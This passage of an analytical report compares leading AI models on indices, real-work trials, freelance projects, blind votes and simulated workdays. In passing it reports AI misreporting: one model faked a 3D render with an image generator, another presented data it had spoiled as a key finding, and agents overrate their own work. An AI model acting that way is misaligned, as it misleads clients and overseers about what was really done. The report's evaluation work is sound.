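A composite index is harder to distort, because contamination on one test affects only part of the total. Public tests make up 40% of the current Artificial Analysis index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by three points. Contamination of the public tests alone could produce that lead only if it inflated Fable's scores on them by an average of 7.5 points more than Astra's (3 / 0.4). That is possible, but it would be a large difference between two companies that train on much of the same internet text. Opus 5.5's one-point lead in October was much less secure, because a difference of 2.5 points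 would have been enough to produce it.

The private tests have no consistent winner either, which suggests that contamination isn't the reason no model leads everywhere. When version 5 of the index appeared, four models from three companies led its five private tests. Moonshot and Meta each led one test, both of them public. Two cases are too few to show that either company tuned its model to the test, but these are the results that most need repeating on private tests.

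## Trials on real work, users' judgments and what benchmarks omit

In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models work that its staff normally do, and none of the models met its standard for employees. According to Hong, the six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which hold the top two places on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such work has no answer key for a model to memorise, but judging it is slow and expensive, so these trials are few and small.

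### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI first tried to automate some of its work in February, when one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand his tasks over to AI. The AI failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger trial in October. Six models each got 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Stewart adds that each model had about as much background material as a new employee, plus its own workspace and Google account. Each model got one attempt per task and no human help.

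Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with an average score of 65%. The score was the share of criteria for an employee's work that a model's output met. Epoch AI would be content to automate a task if a model scored 100% on it.

The models are further from automating this work than that score suggests. If an employee had handed in any of these outputs, Epoch AI would have rejected it or asked for changes. The models may also have met mostly the easier criteria. For example, they suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

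Some of the failures were errors of judgment. In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to follow, but it crammed so much information into a chart that the main point was lost. The leading closed models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

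Fable 5.1 and Astra tied on the 11 tasks, whereas Astra led slightly on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October, with 169 points to Fable 5.1's 166. But 11 tasks are too few to separate models this close. If a model's scores varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, its average would have a standard error of about 6 points (20 / √11).

Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 on the index, as Stewart reported in November. This was eight points more than Fable 5.1 scored, but still not enough to meet the employee standard.

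The finding that no model met the standard depends partly on how Epoch AI chooses its tasks. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps dropping tasks that models can do, models will keep failing the trial until no hard tasks are left. All the tasks also come from one research organisation with its own house style, so a law firm or an animation studio might rank the same models differently.

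### Whether open-ended work is falling behind

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that AI performs better on verifiable tasks than on open-ended ones, and that the gap is growing. Developers' reliance on reinforcement learning is a good reason to expect this, because a program can't easily check whether a chart is clear or an experiment is worth running.

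Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Anthropic's new AI built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Two weeks before that report, however, Epoch AI had described a cluttered chart from Fable 5.1. METR's staff also found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful.

The strongest evidence that benchmark gains carry over to real work comes from the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and web development. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results up to July 2026. Human judges compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's work for the same brief, and the AI succeeds if its deliverable is at least as good.

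| Model | Success rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.3% | 3 |

When the index launched, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, so the top rate rose more than sixfold in less than a year. Mowshowitz says a further large gain by Fable 5.2 is enough on its own to show that the model can do things that were previously impossible.

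The top three models are in the same order as on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in June. Fable 5 clearly leads Opus 4.8, by 7.5 points or about two and a half standard errors. But the comparison wasn't quite equal, because Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the other two had $50. The researchers gave Fable 5 more because its tokens cost more and they wanted most projects to finish within budget. The order further down the table means little. Gemini 3 Pro, which led the Artificial Analysis index in November 2025, came two projects below the older Grok 4 here.

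Better software accounts for part of the rise since the launch. The three newest models worked in Claude Code or Codex, on a computer with more than 30 professional applications, for up to 24 hours per project. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found this useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

The projects also give reason to doubt that task length, which METR's time horizons use to measure difficulty, works as a general measure. Models succeeded about as often on projects that took professionals a long time as on quick ones. They could produce digital art or code in minutes, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game.

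Human judges turned out to be essential. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, for which it gave about the right success rate. It then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, more than twice their true rates. In one project, GPT-5.5 was asked to model a bathroom in 3D and render it, but it made a malformed 3D model and faked the render with an image generator. A judge can discover this only by opening the 3D file. The automated judge still ranked the models nearly correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Tests like AA-Briefcase, which also use language models as judges, may therefore have sound rankings even if their scores overstate the quality of the best models' work.

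Kapoor and colleagues are probably right that models are much better at work a computer can check, and raw scores support them. The best result on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from about 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months, far more than results rose on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance work. But scores on that tier can barely rise further, so the gap between the two benchmarks will shrink if freelance scores keep rising at all, whatever happens to the underlying abilities. The freelance results are also good evidence that models are improving quickly at open-ended work, though from a very low starting point.

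### Blind votes and live sessions

Arena collects blind votes from far more people than Epoch AI or the Center for AI Safety could hire. It ranks models by finding the ratings that make all the votes, taken together, most probable, using the same kind of formula that converts Elo gaps into expected wins on AA-Briefcase.

This is fairer than counting wins, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Suppose model A gets 60% of the votes against B, and B gets 60% against C. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case. The formula multiplies these odds, so it predicts that A would beat C at odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if no visitor ever compared the two.

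Voters tend to like long answers with headings and lists. Arena can correct for this by adding a term to the formula:

log-odds that A wins = s_A − s_B + c × d

Here s_A and s_B are the models' ratings, d is the difference in length or formatting between the two answers, and c is how strongly that difference attracts votes. Arena estimates c and the ratings together from the votes, so a model gains less from padding its answers. This doesn't correct for confident mistakes that voters don't notice.

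Agent Arena, the site's leaderboard for agents, estimates models' effects from live use. This is difficult because people may give harder jobs to the models they consider stronger. In an invented example, model A completes 90% of easy jobs and 50% of hard ones, while model B completes 80% and 40%. If four fifths of A's jobs are hard and only one fifth of B's are, A completes 58% of its jobs and B completes 72%. B looks 14 points better although it is 10 points worse at both kinds of job. Assigning models to sessions at random solves this by giving each model a similar mix of jobs. Otherwise the estimate must adjust for the difficulty of each job, which is hard to measure.

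According to the software company Improvado, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on Agent Arena in September, but its error range overlapped with those of its rivals, so its lead was not clear. Improvado also ran Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on four everyday tasks of its own. It preferred Fable for writing, long documents and careful analysis, and Astra for mathematics, operating a computer and large numbers of short jobs.

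A model can also rank first overall and still have a serious weakness. In June 2026, Fable 5 ranked first overall in Arena's agent rankings but seventeenth for steerability, which is how well a model responds to a user's directions. A user who hands over a whole job and waits for the result might not notice, but one who corrects the agent as it works could reasonably prefer one of the sixteen models ranked above it for steerability.

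### What experienced users report

Individual users' reports are weak evidence about which model leads, because a writer tries only a few tasks, usually knows which model is answering, and seldom runs the same task on every rival. But independent writers' reports are more useful than the customer testimonials in launch announcements, which the company selects. Mowshowitz describes the testimonials for Fable 5.2 as AI-written. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in a good reception because it was approaching a stock market listing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*).

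Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, uses Opus 5.5 for most things and Fable 5.2 when a task is unusually hard, complex or long. For most purposes, he expects no appreciable difference between them. He considers Opus 5.5 better for editing and runs it at max effort unless he is in a hurry. He notes that Opus 5.5 keeps its lead on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, where a judge assesses the finished work. Those results agree with his preference in editing, although the two could have different causes.

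Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, used Fable 5.2 before its launch. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) says the model is "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means one that matches most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. He calls it "Jagged AGI" because it is still well below human level at some parts of many tasks.

His trials were much more varied than most benchmarks:

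- **Hardware.** Fable 5.2 turned a tiny USB keyboard into a game console. It worked out how to control the keys, knob and joystick from the code of two existing apps, and its six games worked at the first attempt.
- **Business.** Mollick asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable 5.2 considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople about public works before they go out to bid. It read the agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan.
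- **Literature.** It recreated a notoriously demanding course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was dull and the second childish. It also explained lines of poetry confidently without considering what Auden had written about them.

Fable 5.2 fixed each of the problems with the Auden course within minutes once Mollick pointed them out, but it hadn't detected any of them itself. GPT-6 Astra also didn't detect that its own token limit had spoiled its experiment. The second agent's work in the freelance trials suggests that a model can catch some of these faults when it only has to review, so a better harness may fix part of the weakness. Mollick's account shows how a leading model fails, but it is little help in ranking Fable 5.2 because he doesn't compare it with its rivals.

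A model's popularity can also differ from its test results. Kan and colleagues observe that some social media users called Gemini 4 Neon the best model in the world, while many criticised GPT-6.2 Astra. On the researchers' own benchmark, GDPx, Astra came first and Neon sixth. They think users mostly favour models that are pleasant to work with, because few people have problems hard enough to reveal the difference in ability. They themselves find OpenAI's newest models very unpleasant, and attribute this to intensive reinforcement learning combined with poor example answers.

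That explanation is plausible, but Kan and colleagues have an interest in defending their benchmark. For someone who works with a model all day, the model's quality includes how easy it is to work with.

### Other languages, long days and colleagues

Most leading benchmarks are in English. In 2024, Singh, Romanou and colleagues published Global MMLU, a version of the MMLU exam in 42 languages. They found that 28% of the questions required knowledge of a particular culture, and that most questions about geography concerned North America or Europe. The ranking of models differed between the whole exam and the culturally dependent questions alone.

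That study shows that the order can change, but its models are too old to show which would lead today. An exam is also a poor test of the work agents now do. An agent handling Swahili invoices has to read them, search for local rules and write to suppliers, and weak Swahili could affect every step.

Most tests also end after one task, but an employee has to manage several at once. *ORGWorld*, a benchmark from December 2026, simulates nine-hour workdays at 56 companies, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Each company has nine workplace systems, a handbook of 29 documents and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent handles routine requests while working with colleagues on projects across several departments, and new tasks can arrive during the day. It passes only if it completes every duty and does nothing prohibited.

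Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%. On the single business workflows in AutomationBench, Carbon beat Fable 5.2. If each model tried each workday once, Fable passed 39 and Carbon 31. Two equally good models would differ by eight days or more about one time in nine, so the reversal isn't certain. The gap between these two and most of the other models is far too large to be due to chance.

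Epoch AI tests long stretches of unsupervised work differently, using the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*. At the easiest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of its games. At the hardest, GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20%, Astra wins 17%, and the other models tested win almost none. The best human players win about 85% at that difficulty. Epoch AI also tested the game's 2026 sequel, which models know less about. Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's. Astra's skill therefore doesn't come only from having read about the first game.

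OpenAI's models lead in the video game and Anthropic's in the simulated workday, so sustaining a long task doesn't seem to be a single ability in which one company leads. Neither test covers weeks of work, when small mistakes can build up and circumstances change. Mollick's business could have shown this, but he stopped it at the demonstration stage because he worried it would take customers' money and give them nothing good in return. The colleagues in the simulated workday are also more predictable than real ones, who forget, disagree and go on holiday.

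### Models that the public can't use

Rankings also leave out models that companies have not released, or have released only to a few customers. This affects the order only in some cases. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and released it to everyone on 13 October. Argon scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, three points below the leaders, so including it earlier would not have changed the top of the ranking. But Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index before its general release.

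Replacing Fable 5.2 with its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, would hardly change the ranking on Terminal-Bench-Science. It could matter more in cybersecurity and some parts of biology, where Fable's filters apply.

Outsiders can't rank unannounced models, and they learn about them mainly from results that the companies choose to publish. Even METR, which specialises in evaluating dangerous abilities, based its November assessment on public models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). If a company already uses a stronger model internally, that assessment understates how much AI can speed up the company's own research.
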